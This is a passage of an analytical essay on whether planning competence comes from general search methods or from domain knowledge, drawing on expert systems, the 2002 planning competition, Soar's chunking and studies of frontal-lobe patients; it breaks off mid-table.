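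This limitation matters less now than it did in 2022. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, running the same weights again for each new piece of text, so it can spend much more computation on a hard problem. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites several proofs that transformers working this way can in principle carry out any computation. Training may still not teach them a general search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a planning algorithm inside a recurrent network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but other kinds of network may learn something different.

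### Whether training favours short programs

Vendrov did not concede the compactness argument in that exchange. The argument requires training to favour behaviours with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce them. Vendrov thought that training favours small weights instead. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so favours networks with a small norm (the overall size of their weights).

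Vendrov also doubted that large networks contain short programs. If they did, engineers should be able to reproduce the behaviour of a language model such as GPT-3 with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, but performance fell sharply once the parameter count was cut by more than about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half of the parameters being free to vary would already be a lot, and that this freedom might involve combinations of parameters, in which case engineers could not simply remove the spare ones. Bushnaq also had some mathematical hints that small norms and short programs might be nearly the same thing. Vendrov answered that this would be "definitely a crux for me".

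Four years later, Musat proved a version of the equivalence. The proof concerns transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed amount *δ*, up to some maximum. Let *K*(*f*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, and let *θ* be the weights of a network that computes it. As *K*(*f*) grows, the smallest possible norm satisfies

min ‖*θ*‖ₚᵖ / *δ*ᵖ ~ *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*),

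where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. If every weight has to be −1, 0 or 1, the left side is just the smallest number of non-zero weights that can compute *f*. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need roughly 50,000 of them, if the approximation is already accurate at that size. The logarithm appears because a description of the network has to record where each non-zero weight is.

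This supports the compactness argument on the point Vendrov called a crux. But the theorem concerns the smallest norm that any choice of weights could achieve, and gradient descent may never find those weights. Musat's network can also run for as many steps as the program needs, so the proof gives no reason to think that training favours a short, slow search when computation is limited.

Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025) sketches a version of the argument that includes such limits, in which learning in recurrent networks might correspond to learning over programs with bounded length, running time and memory. Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) then proves a related result about an idealised Bayesian learner. This learner starts by treating all settings of the weights within some range as equally likely, then shifts its confidence towards those that predict the data well. Its total error cannot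 exceed that of any particular setting by more than a small tolerance plus the number of bits needed to locate that setting. If one in about a million settings makes nearly the same predictions, that number is 20. So behaviours that occupy more of the space of weights are easier to learn, much as johnswentworth had argued informally.

The argument still needs a proof that short, efficient programs occupy a large share of that space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary kinds of network, and found it harder than expected to prove for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Gradient descent may also find different solutions from the idealised learner, because it can only move through the space in small steps. Even if training does favour short, efficient programs, it would produce a general planner only if that were the shortest program that performs well on the training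 tasks. For a narrow set of tasks, a few rules about the domain could be shorter.

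## The case that competence comes from domain knowledge

In the late 1960s, a group at Stanford University concluded that rules about a domain mattered far more than a general method. The group had spent several years on DENDRAL, a program for chemists, and attributed its success to the chemistry they had put into it. Their work led to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field, often as if-then rules.

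### DENDRAL and MYCIN

DENDRAL works out how the atoms of an organic molecule fit together. A chemist supplies the formula and readings from instruments such as a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and measures the masses of the fragments. The program generates structures that fit the formula, predicts the readings each one would give, and ranks them by how well the predictions match. This method, called generate and test, works for almost any problem, but it is slow when there are many candidates.

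Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, and Edward Feigenbaum, who helped make DENDRAL, wrote *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). In it, they give the number of structures that remained for one formula, C₂₀H₄₃N, as DENDRAL's makers added knowledge to the program.

| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
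| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrometer | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

At one structure per second, testing the first list would take more than 16 months. Lenat and Feigenbaum remark that an engineer might one day achieve the same speed-up with 43 million processors, but that in 1965 one could already achieve it by asking a chemist. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of knowledge, however, because the last step also gave the program new evidence about the molecule. Feigenbaum explained in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that this step added readings from a second instrument as well as rules for interpreting them.

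DENDRAL's generator could list the possible structures of any molecule, and no chemist could match it at that. The program could also interpret instrument readings about as well as experts, but only for the few families of molecules whose rules its makers had supplied.

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. One of its rules applies when a blood culture from a patient with weakened defences contains a rod-shaped organism that tests negative on a standard stain. The rule assigns a certainty of 0.6 out of 1 that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN started from a possible conclusion, found the rules that could support it, and checked their conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor. In a preliminary evaluation, most of the expert judges rated its decisions the same as, or as good as, their own in 90% of cases.

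Feigenbaum's group then replaced MYCIN's infection rules with 55 rules about lung disease. This took less than 50 hours with an expert and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. The resulting program, PUFF, agreed with the expert on roughly 90% to 100% of 150 new cases, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required.

PUFF gives some support to both sides. Its reasoning engine was separate from the rules and worked in a new field within weeks, but without the 55 rules it could not have diagnosed anything. Feigenbaum accepted that the two parts were separate and argued that "in the knowledge is the power". His examples are only indirect evidence about planning, since DENDRAL and PUFF infer what is true and do not have to order actions.

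Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971), in *On Generality of Problem Solving*, had already argued that even people, the best general problem-solvers known, perform weakly outside their specialities, and that little expertise transfers from one speciality to another. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra.

### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this experience into the Knowledge Principle, and published a longer version of their argument in 1991. The principle states that a system performs a complex task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it can bring to the task, including concepts, facts, models, methods and heuristics about the domain. They explain that searching often takes a lot of work, while storing the result for reuse takes little. For example, someone who has spent an hour finding the quickest way to work has no reason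 to search again the next morning.

Lenat and Feigenbaum described three thresholds of knowledge. A system reaches the first when it knows enough to state the problem properly. Each further piece of knowledge is then worth more than the one before, until the system reaches the second threshold and is as competent as an ordinary practitioner. After that, new knowledge mostly helps with rare cases, until the system reaches the third threshold and is a complete expert. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that as many again would bring a system much of the way to full expertise. They thought knowledge was far more valuable than search below the competence threshold, but that the two were fairly evenly balanced above it.

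Lenat and Feigenbaum count search methods as knowledge, which answers the objection that a system still has to know how to search. On their view, a system either knows a method already or finds it by using another method that it knows. They also propose that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated new way of controlling a program, because control strategies are knowledge too. This makes part of their position impossible to refute. If every method counts as knowledge, then the core of GPS was knowledge too, and nobody could ever find competence that came from anything else. But evidence can test their claim about *specific* knowledge, which is that only a small portion of what a system knows can apply across domains without losing most of its power.

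Expert systems also had a weakness that Lenat and Feigenbaum called brittleness. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People fail more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, remember other products from the same manufacturer, look for "leaks" as if the current were water, or switch the device off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore added the Breadth Hypothesis, which states that coping with unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing analogies with distant fields. They admitted having less hard evidence for this than for the Knowledge Principle. If the hypothesis is right, a system could look like a general planner because it knows a little about almost everything.

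### Generality and power

Newell approached the same choice by comparing methods. According to *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, he hoped to explain every problem-solving method as an improvement on generate and test. He wanted to clarify how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them).

A method's power and generality tend to conflict because a method gains power by using some feature of the problem, which restricts it to problems that have that feature. For example, generate and test opens any combination lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, in at most 1,000 attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct number, a burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 30. The second method is much more powerful, but it fails on a lock that doesn't click.

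Newell called methods that require few assumptions about a problem "weak methods"; means-ends analysis, the strategy GPS used, is one of them. In *Automatic Problem Solving*, Earl Sacerdoti, who wrote the planner Noah, expressed the usual view that weak methods are quite general but insufficient in practice for problems of any significant complexity. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated the argument over power and generality to 1965–1975 and a related one over search and knowledge to 1965–1980.

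Two methods can apply to the same range of problems while one is far more efficient, so the trade-off does not determine how much power a general method can have. Delete relaxation, for instance, made planners faster in many domains by using only the lists of effects that all Strips-style tasks share. So the practical question is how much power domain-specific knowledge can still add.

### The 2002 planning competition

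*The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) reports the results of the 2002 competition, which let researchers compare planners that had hand-written advice with planners that had none. Fourteen planners took part, and the domains included deliveries, satellite observations and Mars rovers. Three teams wrote advice for each domain they entered. TLPlan and TALplanner used rules to discard bad choices and promote good ones during search, and SHOP2 used recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The other planners received only the domain and problem files. The table compares the three advised planners with the three unadvised planners that solved the most problems.

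| Planner | Advice | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Hand-written | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | Hand-written | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | Hand-written | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | None | 508 | 331 |
| FF | None | 284 | 237 |

The advised planners solved more than 99% of the problems they attempted, while the three automatic planners solved between 65% and 87%. These percentages understate the difference in one respect, because the advised planners were given many larger problems that the organisers thought were too hard for the automatic planners. The organisers may have been too pessimistic, since FF tried 76 of the larger problems and solved 70.

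A fairer comparison uses the smaller problems that both groups could attempt, 102 at each of four levels. On ordinary Strips tasks, FF and TLPlan both solved 97 of the 102. On tasks whose actions had fixed durations, LPG and TLPlan both solved 100. The gap was widest on tasks involving quantities such as fuel, where LPG and SHOP2 both solved only 83. The best advised planner was consistently faster at every level, but its plans were not consistently better. On fixed-duration tasks, LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's.

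On small problems, then, the main disadvantage of general planners was that they were slower. It is also unclear why planners given human advice were faster. Long and Fox note that in several Strips domains, a heuristic like FF's seemed to rule out every state that the advice people usually wrote would rule out. In those domains, the automatic planner appeared to derive much of what the human adviser knew.

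Advice made a larger difference in one set of satellite problems. The stated goals were nearly trivial, such as having each satellite point at a certain target at the end, but the organisers scored plans by how much data the satellites collected. FF achieved the goals with short plans that collected no data. The advised planners produced plans that collected a great deal, because their programmers understood what the satellites were for and wrote this into the advice.

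Writing the advice also took effort, which Long and Fox tried to measure but could not. The teams had about two months to study the domains, write rules and test them, and one competitor said that the results would have been significantly worse with less time. Hendler and colleagues likewise list the difficulty of acquiring knowledge among the drawbacks of domain-dependent planners, and add that a design made for one domain may not suit another. The knowledge principle does not explain how the teams produced good advice so quickly for domains they had to learn from descriptions. They may have relied on experience with similar domains, or on a general ability, which is less important under the knowledge principle.

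### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some defenders of domain knowledge appeal to a mathematical result. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready considered searches through a finite set of candidates, each of which has one of finitely many possible scores. Let *f* be a function that gives every candidate its score. A search algorithm *a* examines *m* different candidates, choosing each one in the light of the scores so far, and records a sequence of scores *d*. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

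Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores, and no algorithm finds good candidates sooner on average than another.

Suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two different boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever boxes they choose and even if they use what they find in the first box to choose the second. A clever strategy helps only if some arrangements are more likely than others.

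Real problems are not spread evenly across all possible functions. Consider 1,000 candidates, each either good or bad. They can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ has such a short description. Almost all the functions the theorem covers are therefore lists with no pattern. A planning task whose actions fit in a few lines of PDDL is one of the rare exceptions, and a general method can exploit its regularities. The theorem also assumes that an algorithm learns about *f* only by examining candidates, while a planner can read how the actions work before trying any.

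The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over all functions, DENDRAL's chemical rules do no better than guessing. Any successful method has to suit the problems it is used on, but the theorem doesn't determine how broad that set of problems is. It could be all molecules of one family or all tasks that someone can describe in Strips.

### Are language models bound to what they know?

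The ARC Prize Foundation presented a modern version of the knowledge view in *ARC-AGI-3* in spring 2026. It argued that language models' reasoning ability is tied to their knowledge, whereas human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. Models scored very poorly on its new benchmark at first, but they beat it within months.

The foundation's main reason is the pattern of progress. It holds that reasoning models can automate work in any domain if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the domain and can get exact feedback on whether its answer is right. Programming meets both conditions, because models are trained on a great deal of code and a computer can run tests on what they write. The foundation concludes that models are still bound to training on specific tasks, although they now learn chains of reasoning for those tasks as well as answers. It therefore rejects the common description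 of their intelligence as "jagged", meaning strong in some places and oddly weak in others.

The foundation also describes how training could make such a model look more general than it is. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles of one type, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model may have practised on something close to almost every puzzle in a test, even if it has never seen the test. The foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that models had extensive experience of its older puzzles. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model used the correct colour names in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention the colour code or the benchmark's name.

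The Gemini example is good evidence of familiarity, but it doesn't show how much the model's success depended on that familiarity. The pattern of progress is also ambiguous. Exact checking provides a clear reward for reinforcement learning, so a model learning a general planning method would probably also improve first where checking is easy. Progress is also easier to measure in those domains. To show that reasoning depends on knowledge, researchers would need to vary a model's knowledge of a domain while keeping the training signal and task difficulty the same.

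The foundation accepts that reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training than earlier language models could, but says they still need extensive knowledge of the domain. It disagrees more sharply with Feigenbaum and his colleagues about human ability, since they considered people weak outside their specialities. The two positions are compatible only if people start out weak in a new field but can learn it from very little experience.

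### What the knowledge view predicts

Both views predict that knowledge helps, so success in a familiar domain does not show which is right. Their predictions differ when a system receives a complete description of a task in an unfamiliar domain. If planning relies on a general method, the description is all the system needs. On the knowledge view, the description takes the system past Lenat and Feigenbaum's first threshold, where it can state the problem, but leaves it well short of competence. More search time should then help little on large tasks, because the number of possibilities grows so quickly.

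If competence comes from domain knowledge, training a model to schedule deliveries should make it better at that task, and perhaps at planning bus timetables, but barely help it plan a chemical synthesis. If training improves a general method, the model should plan better in any domain where it can predict the effects of its actions. Two models with equal knowledge of a domain could then differ widely in how well they plan in it, whereas the knowledge view gives little reason to expect such a difference.

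The Breadth Hypothesis makes these predictions harder to test, because a system that succeeds in a new domain may have found an analogy with one it knows, as an engineer does when treating a circuit like plumbing. The two views therefore differ most clearly on tasks that don't usefully resemble anything the system has encountered. On those tasks, the knowledge view predicts that performance will fall steeply even if the task is fully described.

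## A fixed architecture that turns knowledge into plans

A system has to search for the answer to a new problem, but it can then store that answer as knowledge. Some researchers therefore treat general methods and domain knowledge as two stages of one process. In their view, an intelligent system has fixed machinery, called a cognitive architecture, that works the same way on every task, and what this machinery does depends on the knowledge put into it.

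Soar, which Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom developed from 1982 onwards, is one of the two oldest and most widely used architectures. The other, ACT-R, focuses more on modelling human thought and relating it to brain structure.

*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes an ideal agent that takes an action whenever it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. The paper calls a real system intelligent to the degree that it approximates this ideal, and general to the degree that it can handle a wide range of goals and knowledge. Someone who knows the rules of chess has, in principle, all the information needed to find the best move, but usually cannot work it out. Planning helps a system use the knowledge it already has.

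### How Soar chooses what to do

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states and the operators that lead from one state to another. It stores its knowledge of what to do as if-then rules. Before each decision, every rule whose conditions hold adds information to a temporary working memory, until no rule has anything more to add. Some rules add preferences, which can mark an operator as acceptable, as one to reject, or as better than another. A fixed procedure that contains no knowledge of any particular task then combines the preferences to select an operator.

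Soar reaches an impasse when the preferences do not settle the choice, when no rule proposes an operator, or when it has no rule for carrying out the operator it has selected. It responds to any impasse by automatically creating a subgoal to find the missing knowledge (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). For example, a robot might select "fetch" without having a rule that performs the whole errand. In the subgoal, it can choose smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. If one of these causes another impasse, Soar creates a further subgoal.

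Soar plans without a separate planning module. When several operators are tied, it creates a subgoal to select the best one. There it can try each operator on an internal model, evaluate the result, and look further ahead if necessary. If its rules already favour one operator, it acts without planning.

When Soar resolves an impasse, a process called chunking stores the result as a new rule. Chunking traces back through the rules that produced the result to find the pre-impasse facts that the result depended on. These facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. When the conditions hold again, the rule supplies the result immediately, without another impasse or search.

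The idea of chunking came from psychology. *In Pursuit of Mind* recounts how Newell and Rosenbloom found that people speed up with practice in much the same way across a wide range of tasks. The time that a task takes on the *N*th attempt is roughly

*T* = *BN*^(−*α*),

where *B* is the time taken on the first attempt and *α* measures how quickly the person improves. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time. Newell and Rosenbloom proposed that people improve by building up chunks.

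### One scheme for many methods

Programmers usually write each weak method as a separate program, so something has to choose which program to run. *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) proposes a single scheme that produces whichever method suits the available knowledge of the task. *SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) illustrates this with the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles and a gap fill a three-by-three board. A player can slide any adjacent tile into the gap.

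```
Start        Goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

Seven rules define the puzzle for Soar. They select the problem space, set up the starting position and the goal, propose and carry out legal moves, and detect success. They contain no advice about which move to make. Soar also has 52 general rules about its own operation, such as how to respond to a tie. With only this knowledge, it performs an unfocused depth-first search, following one line of randomly chosen moves before it tries another.

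The first piece of advice is a rule that ranks sliding a tile straight back as the worst option. With this rule, Soar still searches blindly, but it no longer undoes its last move when it has an alternative.

The second is a rule to prefer any move that puts a tile in its goal position. Soar now behaves as if it were running means-ends analysis, because it chooses moves that reduce the difference between the board and the goal. At the start it can move tile 5, 6 or 7, and it chooses 6, which belongs where the gap is. After that, none of 1, 4 and 8 can move straight into place, so the rules do not settle the choice and Soar reaches an impasse.

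Suppose a programmer replaces this second rule with a way to score moves. A move scores 1 if it takes a tile into place, −1 if it takes a tile out of place and 0 otherwise, and Soar prefers higher scores. It now tries each move in a subgoal and makes the one with the best score. This is steepest-ascent hill climbing, a method that always takes the step with the greatest immediate improvement. Leaving out moves that would undo the previous one, the solution can go as follows:

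| Step | Scores of available moves | Tile moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 scores 1; 5 and 7 score −1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 and 8 score 0; 4 scores −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 scores 1; 3 scores −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 scores 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 scores 1; 7 scores −1 | 8 |

At step 2, Soar chooses between 1 and 8 at random. If it picks 1, it still reaches the goal but takes nine moves instead of five.

Soar needs no separate program for hill climbing, because the method follows from the scores and the preference for higher ones. If Soar knew that an opponent made every other move, it would instead perform a minimax search, which assumes that the opponent will make the best reply. Newell and colleagues obtained essentially all the familiar weak methods in this way.

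But *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* points out that people, not Soar, have to develop the pieces of knowledge that produce these methods. It also quotes Laird and Newell, who admit that the scheme will fail at some point as knowledge about a task becomes more complex, and that they "do not know where such a boundary lies."

### What Soar learns from practice

Chunking makes Soar's rules somewhat more general than the experience that produced them. When Soar scores the first move of tile 6, the result depends on whether the tile belongs where the gap is. The tile's number doesn't affect the score, so chunking leaves it out of the new rule. The rule gives a score of 1 to any move that puts a tile in its place. However, its conditions require the problem space to be the eight puzzle, so it cannot help with any other task.

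In one eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 states without chunking. With chunking on, it examined 15, because rules it learned early in the attempt helped later. When it repeated the problem, it examined 10. After practicing instead on a puzzle with a different start and goal, it examined 16, so some learning carried over between problems in the same domain. However, chunking did not improve the scoring system, and any mistakes in the scores became part of the new rules.

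In *R1-Soar*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1985) report an experiment on a more practical task. They rebuilt part of R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. R1 decided where each component should go, given requirements such as power and cabling. By about 1984 it had 3,300 rules. The first version of R1-Soar covered about 16% of what R1 could do.

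The basic version of R1-Soar encoded the possible operations, the desired result and the constraints, but included no advice about which operation to choose. It had 232 rules, including Soar's general ones. The researchers then added two rules of advice, followed by eight more. The table gives the number of decision cycles each version needed for one small configuration task. A cycle took about a second.

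| Advice | Chunking off | Chunking on | Repeated after chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| 2 rules | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| 10 rules | 150 | 90 | 7 |

Two hand-written rules reduced the work by 86%, which fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that a little knowledge can save a great deal of search. But the version without them also solved the problem, and it then turned its search into 59 new rules. Soar needed so many partly because they were more specific than the hand-written ones. The basic version therefore acquired domain competence through a general method. Newell and colleagues argue that this kind of learning always requires some way to reach a goal before the system has the relevant knowledge, and that weak methods provide it.

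The last column is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because Soar was repeating an identical task. A later version, which covered about 25% of R1, better shows how far the learning spread. Newell and colleagues ran it on 15 typical orders. After two rounds of practice on the same orders, the total number of cycles fell by 84%, and 11 of the orders took only nine cycles each. During the first round, however, practice on one order had little effect on the others, and sometimes slowed them down when an overly general chunk misdirected the search. Some of the hand-written rules also tested for exact numbers, which made the chunks harder to apply to other orders. The experiment is good evidence that stored results can replace search, but it provides little evidence that they helped with new orders.

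### How practice hides planning

After practice, R1-Soar configures a computer in seven cycles without any search. A simple program that looked up stored configurations could do the same. The two would differ when a customer changed the order enough that no stored rule applied. The lookup program would have no answer, while Soar would reach an impasse and start searching.

A test that uses only familiar tasks may therefore miss a general planner. Examining the system's internal activity during such a task may also miss it, because the search may not be running. However, the absence of visible search is not evidence of a hidden planner, since a system that could not plan would also show no search.

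Tests on unfamiliar tasks can mislead as well. With chunking on, the basic version of R1-Soar needed 485 cycles for its first attempt and 7 for its second. If a tester had stopped each attempt after 400 cycles, Soar would have failed the new task and passed the familiar one. The knowledge view predicts the same difference, but here the system has a general method and runs out of time. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to give the system more time on the new task and see whether it succeeds.

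### Who supplies the problem space?

The main criticism of Soar is that a person does much of the work of solving a problem before Soar starts. In the eight puzzle, someone decided what counted as a state and which moves were possible. Newell and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge was "simply posited", because Soar had no way to acquire it from the outside world. They also list abilities that Soar lacked, including acquiring new tasks automatically, creating new ways to represent them, and planning deliberately in the way other AI systems did.

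These choices also affect how well Soar learns. In another experiment with the eight puzzle, it learned 35 sequences of moves, each of which put one more tile in place while restoring the tiles already placed. When the programmers described the board as a grid of numbers, Soar needed 112 rules to store the sequences. They then described each tile's position relative to the other tiles and to its destination, and added a test that checked progress towards the goal step by step. With these changes, Soar needed only 61 rules. Many of them also worked when the arrangement of tiles was rotated or reflected, so the programmers had supplied part of Soar's ability to generalise.

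R1-Soar also depended on its designers' analysis of the configuration task. They divided the task into problem spaces that closely matched the physical steps of assembling a computer. Digital Equipment Corporation later drew on this structure when it revised R1, which suggests the analysis was useful even without Soar.

Newell and Gregg Yost made such work easier with TAQL, a tool that let users write in terms of problem spaces instead of individual rules. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, Yost built expert systems with it at least as fast as developers using domain-specific tools. But a person still had to work out what the problem space should contain.

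Soar's designers reply that choosing a problem space is a decision like any other. If Soar cannot make the choice, it reaches an impasse and can search for a suitable problem space in a subgoal. Soar can therefore reason about how to formulate a task, which GPS could not do. But this search needs its own problem space. Its states might be possible descriptions of the task, and its operators ways to revise them, but Soar still has to get these from somewhere.

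Later versions get some of this knowledge from other sources. Laird describes agents that learn a task's structure from instruction, and others that use memories of past events to learn what their actions do. A programmer then has less to write in advance, but a teacher who explains a task by listing its useful steps is still supplying part of the problem space.

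## How far human planning depends on knowledge

The programmers who wrote Soar's problem spaces could write them for both sliding-tile puzzles and computer orders, so people must have some way of working out how to approach a new task. johnswentworth treats this versatility as a sign of a general planner, while Feigenbaum's group stressed how weak people are outside their specialities. Research on brain damage, chess and training bears on both claims.

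### Patients who could not organise their errands

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests for frontal damage. Yet all three had severe difficulty with two tests that required them to organise their own time.

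In the Six Elements Test, Shallice and Burgess's patients had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks, and could switch whenever they liked within some rules about order and timing. In the Multiple Errands Test, they went to a street of shops with a list of errands, such as buying a brown loaf, and rules, such as spending as little as possible. They typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients had formed the right intentions but could not bring them back to mind later without a reminder in front of them.

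On this explanation, the patients could plan but failed to act on their plans. Other evidence supports this. Shallice and Cipolotti, in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, describe an experiment in which 45 patients had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing another task, with a stopwatch to help them. Eight patients with damage at the very front of the brain pressed it once every 48 seconds, compared with every 32 seconds for the rest. Pressing a key at regular intervals hardly requires a plan. In a study presented at the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, patients with left frontal damage failed a version of the Six Elements Test mainly because they broke its rules, not because of their strategies.

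Studies of larger groups confirm part of the original finding. According to *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, nine patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex made more errors on errands in a shopping mall than healthy people did, although the two groups' IQs did not differ significantly. But the groups did not differ reliably on the Six Elements Test.

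*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) used a similar test called the Hotel. Participants had nine minutes for three paper-sorting jobs, none of which they could finish, and had to spend as much time as possible on each. The ideal was therefore 180 seconds per job, and a participant's score was the sum of the differences from that ideal, in seconds. Someone who spent all nine minutes on one job would score 720. The 32 patients averaged 335 and the 30 healthy participants 158. The patients also had a lower average IQ, 96 against 107, but this did not account for the difference in scores.

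People can lose the ability to manage several tasks while keeping much of their general intelligence, which supports the idea that the two can vary independently. But these results are poor evidence for a separate planning component. The size of the damage to either of two large brain networks did not predict scores on the Hotel task, and the patients who did worst on lifelike tasks had injuries scattered across the brain. Hotel scores were also only weakly related to scores on a test of judgement about everyday situations. Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks combine so many abilities that almost any brain injury can disrupt them.

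A single case described by Shallice and Cipolotti gives clearer evidence about domain competence. An architect had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe. He had an IQ of 125 and kept the basic skills of his profession, but he could no longer work effectively as an architect. The researchers who studied him thought he could still refine an idea but could not move to a different kind of idea. His case shows that a person can keep professional knowledge but lose the ability to use it on an open-ended job. A double dissociation would also require the opposite case, of someone who plans well after losing professional knowledge.

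### Puzzles with complete rules

Errands leave a lot for the patient to interpret. The Tower of Hanoi and the similar Tower of London fit the definition of a planning task much better, because the starting position, the goal and the legal moves are all explicit. Shallice and Cipolotti report that the two largest studies, with 61 and 59 patients, both found impairments specifically after left frontal damage.

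In the Tower of Hanoi study, the left frontal patients had trouble with problems that required them to first move a piece away from its final peg. Means-ends analysis has the same weakness, because it favours steps that reduce the distance to the goal. The patients had this difficulty only with problems fairly early in the session. They may have learned how to handle such problems and then had less need to work them out, much as chunking lets Soar skip a search it has already done.

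These results link planning to a region of the brain, but tower puzzles also require people to keep track of positions they have only imagined. A patient who loses track of them will plan badly even if the method of planning is intact.

Spector's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Planning* compared people with planning programs. Participants planned sets of chores in which each chore destroyed a condition that the previous one needed, so only one order worked. With eight chores, there are 40,320 possible orders. Planning time grows exponentially with the number of chores for a program that commits to an order as it goes, but only linearly for one that, like Noah, leaves the order open until a conflict appears. Healthy adults and older children also took linearly longer as chores were added, while the time for younger children and patients with frontal damage seemed to rise faster.

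Spector suggested that adults without brain damage leave the order of steps open and that these patients do not. If this is right, people have a planning method that works without special knowledge of chores, and brain damage can remove it. But Spector considered the patient data too limited to be sure, and poor memory for half-finished plans might also make planning long lists disproportionately slow.

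### A network for many kinds of hard task

The neuroscientists John Duncan and Adrian Owen found that difficult tasks in perception, memory and choosing responses activate much the same regions of the frontal and parietal lobes. Duncan calls these regions the multiple-demand network. He argues that the network programs other parts of the brain to do whatever they cannot do automatically, and that it underlies fluid intelligence, the ability to solve hard new problems when earlier learning is of little use.

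This theory could explain why frontal damage often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged. According to *Binet's Error*, Duncan pointed out that intelligence tests also measure crystallized intelligence, which consists largely of acquired knowledge. A patient with a large vocabulary can score points for it without solving anything new. The normal scores of Shallice and Burgess's patients may therefore have hidden some loss of problem-solving ability. But this cannot explain the Hotel results, because Smith and colleagues measured IQ with the Culture Fair test, whose shape puzzles are meant to require little knowledge.

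Data from the same 32 patients gave some support to Duncan's view. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to have lower Culture Fair scores, with a correlation of −0.53. The total amount of brain damage correlated much more weakly with scores, at −0.19.

Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients with brain damage. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence, but damage to language areas did not. The reverse was true for verbal fluency, a test of how many words a person can produce under some rule. Case studies of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, are consistent with this. Shallice and Cipolotti describe three patients with severe grammatical problems, two of whom still made almost no mistakes in some kinds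 of arithmetic, such as subtracting one three-digit number from another.

So language and the ability to solve new problems can vary independently. But language is only one domain, and people know many things they cannot put into words. A cook who has lost most of her speech may still know how long an onion takes to brown. The results therefore do not show that anyone can solve problems well without knowing the subject.

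Researchers also disagree about whether fluid intelligence depends on the multiple-demand network. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on twelve problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which a person chooses the figure that completes a pattern.

| Group | Average number correct out of 12 |
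|---|---|
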